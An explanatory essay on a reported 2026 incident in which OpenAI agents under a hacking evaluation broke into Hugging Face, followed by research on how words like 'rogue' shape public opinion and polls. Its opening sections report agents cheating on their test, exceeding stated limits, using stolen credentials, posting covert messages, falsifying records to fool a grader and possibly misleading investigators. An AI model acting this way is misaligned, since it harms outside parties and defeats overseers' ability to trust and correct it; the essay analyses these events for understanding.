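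The agents were trying to cheat on their test. Each ExploitGym task names a flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Within hours the agents had found how to produce the hidden data without doing the task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a grader would check their records for cheating. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how this grader worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had. OpenAI gave a different account in July, in which the models broke in to get the answers.

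OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators had only six days at the company, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They found that it tended to accept the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Semafor reported one case in which it did not flag an agent's use of stolen credentials as malicious. The report's account of the agents' reasoning is therefore less certain than its count of their messages.

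More details came out in September. On September 9, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter asking how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that the agents had hijacked a German wiki for two months, and that six research groups said the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites. OpenAI then disclosed that agents had accessed Australian and US government databases after failing to complete their tasks, and that in 53 cases agents had posted images that people had uploaded.

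At the end of the month, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee at a hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI". He stressed in his opening statement that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

### How "rogue" became OpenAI's own word

On the day of OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) used the word "rogue" to warn about the future, writing of the growing power of AI models and "the risk of them going rogue". A day later, DW's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) used it to describe the event and attributed that description to OpenAI. Reuters put the word in quotation marks in the headline *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), but wrote in the first sentence that OpenAI had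 "disclosed" that a system had gone rogue. The Hill wrote that OpenAI had "revealed" this, and Democracy Now! wrote that the company had "admitted" it.

OpenAI's announcement does not contain the word "rogue". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the event "a significant security incident" in the statement DW quoted. Somebody at the company may have said "rogue" to a reporter, but going by the published record, the press added the word and attributed it to OpenAI. A reader of these reports could reasonably think the company had admitted that its AI had rebelled.

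Other outlets did not use the word. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* have plain but still alarming headlines. Newport (2026), in *Did OpenAI’s New Model “Go Rogue”?*, collected some of the more excited coverage, including an Associated Press article with the joke that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Newport also links to The Wall Street Journal's story, whose web address mentions both an escape and a "test gone wrong". Two weeks after the announcement, The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) said that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own".

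| Outlet and date | Wording | Type of description | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, 21 July | "breach caused by one of its models" | Plain | A model |
| PYMNTS, 22 July | "OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face" | Plain | Models |
| Fatimah for DW, 22 July | "its AI model went rogue and hacked startup" | Rogue | A model |
| Reuters, 23 July | "OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident" | Rogue | Nobody |
| The Wall Street Journal, July | "escaped and hacked a company" | Escape, test gone wrong | Models |
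| Booth for TIME, 24 July | "How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model" | Loss of control | OpenAI |
| Platformer, late July | "OpenAI's cyberattack against Hugging Face" | Company hack | OpenAI |
| The Week, 4 August | "Have we lost control?" | Rogue, loss of control | "We" |

CNBC's "broke out of" headline also describes the incident as an escape. These are well-known examples rather than a representative sample, so they cannot show which description was the most common. But they do show that an outlet could name OpenAI without holding it responsible. Nearly every outlet named the company, usually as the owner of the models that did the hacking, but only TIME and Platformer presented OpenAI itself as having acted or failed to act. The Week's "we" attributes the failure to all of humanity.

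Several early reports also described a single model or agent that had gone rogue. OpenAI had described a combination of models, though its announcement referred to "the model" in places. By September, the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face* had corrected the number but still used the "rogue" metaphor, describing "hundreds of rogue OpenAI agents".

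### Was the software just doing its job?

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport argued on 27 July that no agent had gone rogue. The models hacked after OpenAI had switched off safeguards against hacking and run them on ExploitGym, which tests whether AI can hack. Newport considers talk of malicious intent nonsensical because a language model only produces text, and a separate control program carries out its plans. He thinks the real problem was "OpenAI's sloppiness". He cites a *Financial Times* report that the company had received a warning about a possible "breakaway hacking incident" and that the break-in left its staff "unsurprised". David Berlind of ZDNET, quoted in The Week, similarly thought that the AI did "exactly what it was designed to do".

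The August reports strongly support the charge of sloppiness. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when tested with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The test environment was not fully sealed, because the agents could reach a service for downloading software. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that such environments are "notoriously insecure". She used to audit high-risk systems of the kind found in nuclear plants. Operators often physically disconnect such systems from the internet.

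The claim that the agents only did what the test asked is much harder to defend. Their instructions told them to use a specific flaw in a specific program and warned that they would fail if they used another method. While considering the attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," but continued anyway. A few others declined to take part, including one that called the activity on the board "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't."

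Higgins makes a similar case about the September findings, arguing that OpenAI had apparently not banned its agents from hacking outside servers and could have told them not to. His argument is more convincing for the government databases, because those agents were doing routine research and some had permission to use the internet. But hundreds of the ExploitGym agents broke the rules they were given, so an instruction would not have been enough. Higgins also suspects that OpenAI didn't ban hacking because it wanted to see whether the agents would do it, but his only evidence is the apparent lack of a ban.

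Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, thinks both sides are partly right. He argues that OpenAI is responsible for its models but does not fully control them. He rejects the idea that the attack was a publicity stunt, because OpenAI failed for days to notice that its models had hacked a business partner, and few companies would advertise that. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, asked in Booth's article what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one.

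Newton wrote before the investigators published the best evidence for his view. The agents divided up the work, and one of them gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Some ran experiments to get information for the others, though this would probably ruin their own test results. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the board joined the attack soon after it began. This is far more organised than Newport's account of a control program carrying out one odd plan.

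The evidence of concealment is weaker. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified material. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. When the agents reasoned about tampering, they always discussed fooling the automated grader rather than people. That is less sinister than trying to deceive people directly, but people rely on the grader's results, so a grader that accepted cheating would have misled OpenAI about what its models could do.

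The two sides disagree mainly about what "designed" means. OpenAI did not design the agents to attack Hugging Face, but its training had encouraged them in that direction. One training run that contributed to the research model rewarded complicated forms of cheating, which became more frequent during the run. OpenAI also believes that the agents learned to communicate without permission because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks. So Newport is right that the behaviour came from how OpenAI built and tested the system, but the system also broke the limits OpenAI had set, as Newton says.

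### Where "rogue" fits

These agents were outside desirable controls, so "rogue" fits them in its broad dictionary sense. The image of a disobedient subordinate also fits better than in earlier cases, because some agents produced text acknowledging a limit and then went past it.

The word is more misleading about the agents' purpose, because most of them were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had given them. OpenAI found, however, that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the group, though even this behavior grew out of the effort to cheat.

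"Rogue" also draws attention to the week of the attack, but an investigator would want to know more about May and June, when OpenAI's training rewarded cheating and its staff saw the first signs of trouble. "Test gone wrong" has the same weakness, since the agents had begun breaking their limits in training weeks before the test started. "OpenAI's cyberattack" correctly places responsibility on the company but could wrongly suggest that someone there ordered the attack.

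TIME's "How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model" is probably the best of the headlines. It names the company, describes a failure rather than a motive, and was still accurate after the August reports, apart from the number of models. It doesn't quite match the policy term, because people had ways to stop the agents, but for most of July nobody at OpenAI was watching. Hugging Face ended the attack on its servers by cutting off the agents' access, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs once it understood what was happening.

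### Were Anthropic's incidents worded the same way?

Anthropic had disclosed a related incident in April. According to Booth, the company discovered that its model Mythos had "gained unauthorized access" during internal use when it emailed a researcher who was having lunch in a park. In the same article, OpenAI's models "broke containment, and attacked a real company". The milder wording for Anthropic's incident seems fair, because Booth describes an unexpected email in that case and a break-in at another business in OpenAI's. Booth used similarly mild wording for a smaller OpenAI incident, writing that another model had "slipped out" of its test environment. OpenAI disclosed that incident a day before it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

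In late September Axios, as quoted by Higgins, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating "tens of thousands of incidents" in which their models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider "problematic". Axios used the same restrained word for both companies. Some of the incidents came from tests in which the companies were trying to make their models misbehave, so the total is weak evidence of how often agents cause trouble in ordinary use. These reports are also too few to show whether the press generally treated Anthropic more gently.

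The Axios report raises a problem for the word "rogue", which normally describes an exception, such as an elephant living apart from its herd. Wijk and colleagues mention that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. If agents from several developers do this, the cause is more likely to be how companies train and supervise them than a defect in one model.

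## Does the wording of a report change what readers believe?

In July 2026, DW wrote that an OpenAI model "went rogue", while Axios described a breach "caused by one of [OpenAI's] models". To test whether such differences change what readers believe, researchers randomly assign people to read the same facts in different words, then compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups almost certainly comes from the wording. The best-known experiments of this kind are about crime, and psychologists have disagreed about what they show.

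### Crime as a beast or a virus

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a paragraph about crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was "a wild beast preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood. The others read that it was "a virus infecting" the city and "plaguing" it. Both versions had the same figures, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

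The researchers had already asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those people wanted to catch the beast and kill or cage it, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. If people carry such beliefs over to crime, readers of the beast version should want more police and prisons, and readers of the virus version should want social reforms such as better schools. The answers fitted this prediction, with 74% of the beast group favouring enforcement, compared with 56% of the virus group.

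Four more experiments varied how people encountered the metaphor. In the last two, people chose what to investigate instead of proposing a solution, and choosing the police or the prisons counted as enforcement.

| How readers met the metaphor | People | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In several phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| In one word of the first sentence | 253 | 71% | 54% |
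| In a synonym exercise before a report without the metaphor | 236 | 64% | 65% |
| In one word of the first sentence, then choosing what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| In one word of the last sentence, then choosing what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |

The synonym exercise had no effect, so thinking of a beast was not enough to make people want more police. The metaphor also had no clear effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky think that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret the vaguer phrases that follow, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". If they are right, a metaphor has the most influence in a headline.

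Hardly any of the students noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the text had mattered most, only 3% pointed to the metaphor, and most chose the crime figures. Researchers would therefore learn very little by asking newspaper readers whether the word "rogue" affected them.

### A replication without the effect

In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a later version of the study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky offered people a list of policies and again found that the metaphor had an effect. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers followed this up with four similar experiments in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They added a plain version, "Crime is a problem", and some versions without the vaguer phrases that might support either metaphor. They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments.

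The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them little more than a one in four chance of detecting a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026. Participants ranked five policies, and the researchers scored each person from 0, if their top two choices were both reforms, to 2, if both were enforcement. The average score was 1.05 for the beast version, 1.09 for the virus version and 1.10 for the plain version.

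Reading about crime at all seemed to matter much more than the wording. In the two experiments that questioned people beforehand, every group moved towards enforcement, and the American average rose from 0.75 to 1.15. However, the earlier question was about large American cities in general, while the later one was about a city with rapidly rising crime, so many participants may have been responding to the facts.

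In a reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky attributed the Steen results to how one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes, was classified. People rated these programmes as slightly closer to enforcement than reform in 2011, but closer to reform by 2014. In data pooled from the largest Steen experiment and a new one, counting neighbourhood watch as enforcement puts the share choosing enforcement at 54% for the beast metaphor and 61% for the virus, the opposite of the prediction. Counting it as reform gives 34% and 30%, a small effect in the predicted direction.

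That defence is weak, even though opinion about neighbourhood watch may well have changed. An effect is not robust if it reverses when researchers reclassify one answer, and the 2011 ratings came from only 35 people. Thibodeau and Boroditsky had better evidence from a second new experiment, which left out neighbourhood watch. They asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and school reform. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group.

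### What a difference of eight points means

If 100 people read the beast version and 100 similar people read the virus version, about 61 of the first group and 53 of the second would choose patrols. If the metaphors moved people only in the expected direction, the wording changed the answers of about eight people in a hundred.

An eight-point shift could decide a close referendum, but it would not have changed the result here because patrols won in both groups. Nobody in this experiment read a version without a metaphor, so it is unclear whether the beast metaphor increased support for patrols, the virus metaphor increased support for schools, or both.

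Political party made a much bigger difference. Among the same participants, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap of 22 points. The 2011 paper reported the opposite pattern, with a difference of 18 to 22 points between metaphors and only eight or nine between parties.

Even the eight-point difference is uncertain. With about 260 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly eight or nine points either way, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as 16 points. In the paper's own test, which counted the choices that matched the metaphor, the result only just reached the usual standard of statistical significance.

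The dispute suggests that a one-word metaphor probably moves opinion by a few percentage points, if at all, rather than by the 18 points found in the first experiment. Small early studies often overestimate effects, since a small effect rarely looks convincing in a small sample. But results about crime may be a poor guide to AI, which is a reason to test AI separately. Steen and colleagues mention a theory that metaphors influence only people who need help understanding the subject, and most people understand burglary better than they understand a language model.

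### Do human-like descriptions make people trust AI?

Critics of human-like language often argue that it makes people trust AI too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 954 people with short advertisements for 16 fictional products, including a tutor, a shopping assistant and an underwater drone. Each product had two descriptions, a plain one and a human-like one in which the system might "know" or "decide" things. Participants saw two products at a time, one with each kind of description, and picked the one they would trust more for their own use.

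Participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times (51% to 49%), a difference that could easily be chance. They often explained their choices by what was at stake. For example, one would rather have AI transport goods than people, and others distrusted both products and chose the one that seemed less bad.

People did prefer one kind of description for some products. They favoured human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems. In the first half of the study they favoured plain descriptions of drones, but this preference disappeared in the second half, which used a different type of human-like wording. With so many products and types of wording to compare, a few differences would probably appear by chance.

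The experiment is good evidence against a general rule that human-like wording increases trust. It is much weaker evidence about news of failures, because none of the products had failed. Participants also had to choose one product from each pair, so their answers show which one they preferred but not how much they trusted either.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave participants something closer to ordinary reading. They edited explanatory articles from sources such as *MIT Technology Review* into human-like and plain versions of seven or eight pages. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do"; the plain version refers instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Some participants read about language models and others about recommendation systems, like those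 that suggest films on Netflix.

The participants were Americans without a background in computer science. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety tests work and whether AI is good for society. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a reading test, which left 815 people, and compared how much each of the two groups' answers had changed.

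For the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. The results for language models alone were less clear. They favoured no effect on seven measures, including the developer's responsibility for harm, but were inconclusive on the AI's own responsibility and on loss of control, the two beliefs that a word like "rogue" seems most likely to affect.

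A fifth group of 97 people read unedited warnings about AI, including part of Anthropic's report on models that blackmailed a fictional executive. Afterwards they took a clearly worse view of AI's effect on society. They also trusted safety testing less, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. So a single session can change readers' views, and an article's content seems to affect them more than its choice of verbs.

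This comparison is also limited because the warnings differed from the explanatory articles in both content and tone, and the human-like edits were mild. The plain versions, for instance, changed "the model answers" to "the model outputs an answer". Calling a model a rogue is much stronger than writing that it answers questions. Hou and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a single reading of everyday human verbs does much harm, but their results provide little evidence about the effect of accusations.

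### Do headlines about extinction distract from present harms?

Some researchers and campaigners worry that talk of human extinction makes people care less about harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about either catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI, except for a control group that read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups would differ in content rather than style.

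In the first experiment, the catastrophic headlines raised readers' average rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest staying the same. The headlines also raised the rating for present harms by 0.18 points, rather than distracting readers from those harms. The third experiment found a similar effect on catastrophic risk (0.25 points), but a smaller and less certain one on present harms.

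One result did suggest that catastrophic headlines distract readers from present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the many tests they had run, the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

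The evidence against distraction is fairly strong for individual readers, at least in the minutes after reading. But critics also worry about institutions, because newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time, even if the public can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions, notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding or regulators' attention.

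People who want the public to act on AI may have their own reasons to write about nearer dangers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend writing about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. Their advice is compatible with the headline experiments, since a warning can raise concern about extinction without persuading anyone to act.

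### Who gets the blame?

Hou and colleagues asked participants to rank the user, the company and the AI by responsibility in a dozen short scenarios. In one, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, and the customer has a life-threatening reaction. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence that human-like wording made little or no difference to any of the three rankings.

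This is compatible with Joo's finding that people blame an AI more when it has a personality, because the studies had different designs. Joo gave a personality to the AI that people then judged, while Hou and her colleagues changed the wording of general articles and then asked about unrelated incidents. A news story about a failure is more like Joo's experiments in this respect, because it describes and names the system that readers will judge.

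People may also blame an AI without being prompted by a label. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user and considered it more of a cause of the losses. About a fifth mentioned the AI's autonomy when explaining their answers.

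Everyone in that experiment read the same story, so it cannot show how different wording would have affected them. It does suggest that the facts of such a case can make people blame the machine even if no reporter calls it rogue. The story's only characters were the user and the AI, so participants had no chance to blame the company that built the AI.

Jurors cannot make a program pay damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors first divided the fault for an accident among everyone involved, including the AI, and then did it again without the AI as an option. One juror had assigned the AI 15% of the fault and, when asked to redistribute it, wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

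The researchers call this "blame leakage". They compare each answer with a rule that assigns the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it, much as an employer normally answers for an employee's mistakes at work. If some of that share goes to the victim instead, the victim may receive less compensation. A description that makes the AI seem responsible could therefore cost an injured person money, even though everyone agrees the AI can't pay. The study did not vary the description, so its results don't show whether the word "rogue" would make readers more likely to shift blame to the victim.

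### The words nobody compared

None of these experiments tested whether calling the same AI failure "rogue", a "glitch" or a "hallucination" changes people's fear or their support for regulation. Hou and colleagues mention "hallucination" as a word that critics dislike but did not test it separately. They also note that few controlled experiments measure how language affects people's views of AI. Claims that "rogue" frightens the public, or that "glitch" calms it, are therefore analogies drawn from other experiments.

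Of the analogous studies, those on beast and virus metaphors suggest that a vivid noun near the beginning might have a small effect, while the study of edited articles suggests that human-like verbs have almost no effect. The catastrophic headlines had a measurable effect, but they added new claims about the world as well as new words. "Rogue" falls between these cases because it is a vivid noun that many readers will also take as information about what the system did.

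If the headline about the Air Force drone had said "malfunctions" instead of "goes rogue," readers would still have believed in a simulation that never took place. If content changes opinion more than wording does, that false belief probably did more harm than the metaphor.

A direct test would be expensive but possible. If opinion on a law is split about evenly, researchers need around 1,600 readers of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Comparing a plain report with five versions that use the child, glitch, hallucination, jailbreak and rogue metaphors would take almost 10,000 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. An experiment with 50 readers of each version would be cheap, but its results would provide almost no evidence either way.

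### One reading and years of coverage

An experiment with a single reading may understate the effect of the press, because most people see these metaphors repeatedly. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that coverage of AI rose tenfold in the six months after ChatGPT's release. A metaphor's effect might also reinforce itself. In the crime experiments, people who read a description of crime as a beast were more likely to want information about police and prisons, so their next article might have strengthened the view they had just formed.

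Past coverage also affects the comparison group. Someone who reads a plain report in 2026 has probably read about rogue AI many times and may think of the word "rogue" unprompted. If years of headlines have already changed that person's opinion, one more will make little difference, and the experiment will find almost no effect even though the earlier coverage had one.

Experiments could just as plausibly overstate the effect. Researchers pay participants to read carefully and then question them within minutes, before the effect can fade. Many newspaper readers skim the headline and move on. They also hear competing descriptions, such as Cal Newport's argument that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. By contrast, participants in Hoes and Gilardi's catastrophic group read five alarming headlines in a row with no opposing view.

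Nobody can estimate the effect of years of coverage by multiplying the effect of one story. If every mention of a beast added eight points to support for street patrols, the whole country would want them after six or seven articles. Repetition could strengthen a belief for a while and then have no further effect, or readers could grow tired of the word and ignore it.

Researchers could learn more by sending two groups of people AI news for several months and questioning them again some weeks after the last story. One group's stories would use "rogue" and the other's would use plain verbs. Both groups would still see other headlines, which would make the difference between them look smaller.

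## Has news coverage changed how the public sees AI risk?

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released in September after a summer of headlines about rogue agents, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The headlines may not explain this concern, because the best-documented rise in worry about AI came before that summer, and in earlier years the news had mostly covered other risks.

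### Which risks the news puts first

Researchers study news coverage through content analysis, which means systematically coding and counting themes or words in a body of texts. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that mentioned harm from AI, then summarise and categorise each harm. This filtering left 16,312 articles, many of which mentioned more than one kind of harm.

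| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 51% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 33% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and emotional distress | 14% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7% |
| Environmental | 2% |

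Only about one article in fourteen mentioned the kind of danger that "rogue" suggests. The figures are approximate because GPT-4o's labels often differed from the researchers'. It scored 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect, when tested on 1,060 harms that two of the researchers had labelled by hand. The researchers therefore reported only the six categories, out of twelve, in which the model found at least 70% of the examples. The categories they left out include system failures, which would probably cover a story about glue on pizza.

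*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, covers six countries and does include failures. GPT-4o sorted harms into seven categories and scored 0.90 against 300 hand-labelled examples. Safety failures and limitations appeared in 20% of American articles and 21% of Israeli ones, the highest shares. But that category includes both unreliable chatbots and machines that might wipe out humanity, so the percentages don't show how many articles were about AI escaping control. The two studies also use the same news database and years, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

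Priorities differed between countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 45% of South African articles but only 25% of Israeli ones. Australian outlets wrote about deliberate misuse most often (39%) and American outlets least often (31%). In the larger study, existential risks were most common in European and Middle Eastern coverage, at 9%, and least common in African coverage. Both studies excluded paywalled articles and covered only news in English, which is a serious limitation for a country like Israel.

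Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36% from left-wing ones. In these articles, right-wing outlets worried about governments making AI "woke", while left-wing outlets worried about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. When they covered safety, left-wing outlets tended to describe chatbots with weak guardrails, and right-wing outlets wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The right-wing group was small, though, at under 6% of about 7,900 articles.

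*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) summarises research suggesting that news coverage encourages readers to think of AI as human. It also describes a 2024 study by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who compared newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT's launch. They found that coverage increased and became more negative, and that it often presented AI as autonomous and beyond human control. This evidence shows a tendency, but neither study counted how often reporters gave AI human traits.

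Both large counts also end in October 2024, so they exclude Claude's blackmail test, the Replit deletion and the summer of 2026. They cannot show whether "rogue" stories have since become a large part of AI news.

### What people compare AI to

The public's own metaphors are better documented. In 2023–24, Cheng and colleagues recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through the survey website Prolific and asked them to complete the phrase "AI is like". They disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's.

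The most common comparisons were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Some of the robot answers mentioned the Terminator. About 4% of people chose a child, usually because a child learns and grows, and 57 people, or 0.5%, chose a thief. None of the twenty main groups was an escaped prisoner or a disobedient employee. The closest comparisons were probably to animals, including a tame wolf and a dog that might suddenly bite.

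To decide whether a metaphor was human-like, the researchers used a language model to calculate which pronoun fit best. "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so comparing AI to a teacher counts as human-like. The share of such metaphors rose by 34% over the study. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and children became more common, while those to computers and search engines became less common.

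The researchers also scored each answer for warmth and competence by comparing it with lists of words that people associate with those qualities. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. The warmth score is crude, since it counted the complaint "It grinds my gears" as warm. But the growing number of answers that compared AI to a friend or teacher is consistent with the rise in warmth.

People who gave warmer metaphors also trusted AI more and were more willing to use it. Those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more, and those who called it a thief trusted it less. The researchers' full model accounts for 21% of the variation in trust, but more than half of that comes from age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI. The type of metaphor added three percentage points, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness added another six. For willingness to use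 AI, the type of metaphor added two points and the scores added five.

Headlines became more negative after ChatGPT's launch, yet the public's metaphors became friendlier, which suggests that alarming headlines don't directly determine how people see AI. Polling by Bentley University and Gallup also found that attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The comparison is rough because the people in the metaphor study may not have seen the headlines that Sanguinetti and Palomo analysed, but many of them had probably tried ChatGPT and found it polite.

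### How poll questions frame the risk

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% of people said they were very concerned and 35% said somewhat concerned. The question mentions the threat before people can raise it themselves, and "could potentially" covers even small chances. Someone who thinks AI has a one in a hundred chance of killing everybody could reasonably be very concerned.

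Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two most important issues. People can therefore tell a pollster they have a serious fear about AI without thinking about it much day to day.

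Poll headlines also frame how the public feels about AI risk. In mid-September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described Americans as seeing a risk. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described them as afraid, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described them as terrified. All three may have been covering the same poll. The Express Tribune reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk", which is much milder than terror.

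Pollsters also adopt words from the news. Quinnipiac University opened its September announcement with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", although the survival question did not use the word "rogue". It also reported that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to establish "guardrails" for AI, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. The metaphor may therefore have made little difference to the guardrails result, though that question seems easy to agree with.

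Despite these problems, surveys clearly show that more Americans view AI negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of randomly selected Americans and found this result in all five, even though each used a different question. The margin depended heavily on the answer options. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle option in June 2026, 37% chose it, 52% were more concerned than excited, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

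### Did worry rise after July 2026?

Only one of the surveys that Roser compared took place entirely after OpenAI's July announcement, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the summer's news affected opinion. The best evidence comes from Quinnipiac, which has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported in March that 55% expected more harm, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September the figure was 53%.

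Pollsters also often ask about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives figures from February, and YouGov (2026) gives figures from May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on 2,140 interviews in late September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

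| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | Harm or good in daily life | 44% more harm |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | The same | 55% more harm |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | The same | 53% more harm |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Pace, with a "not sure" option | 63% too quickly |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Pace | 71% too fast |
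| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Pace | 64% too fast |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Whether extinction from AI is likely | 27% likely |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Concern about human survival | 73% concerned |

Most of the nearly threefold gap in fear of extinction between the last two rows probably comes from differences in the questions, not from a rise over the summer. The results on pace don't show a rise either. In Pew's poll, 16% were not sure, and if they had been made to choose, the February figure could have been anywhere from 63% to 79%.

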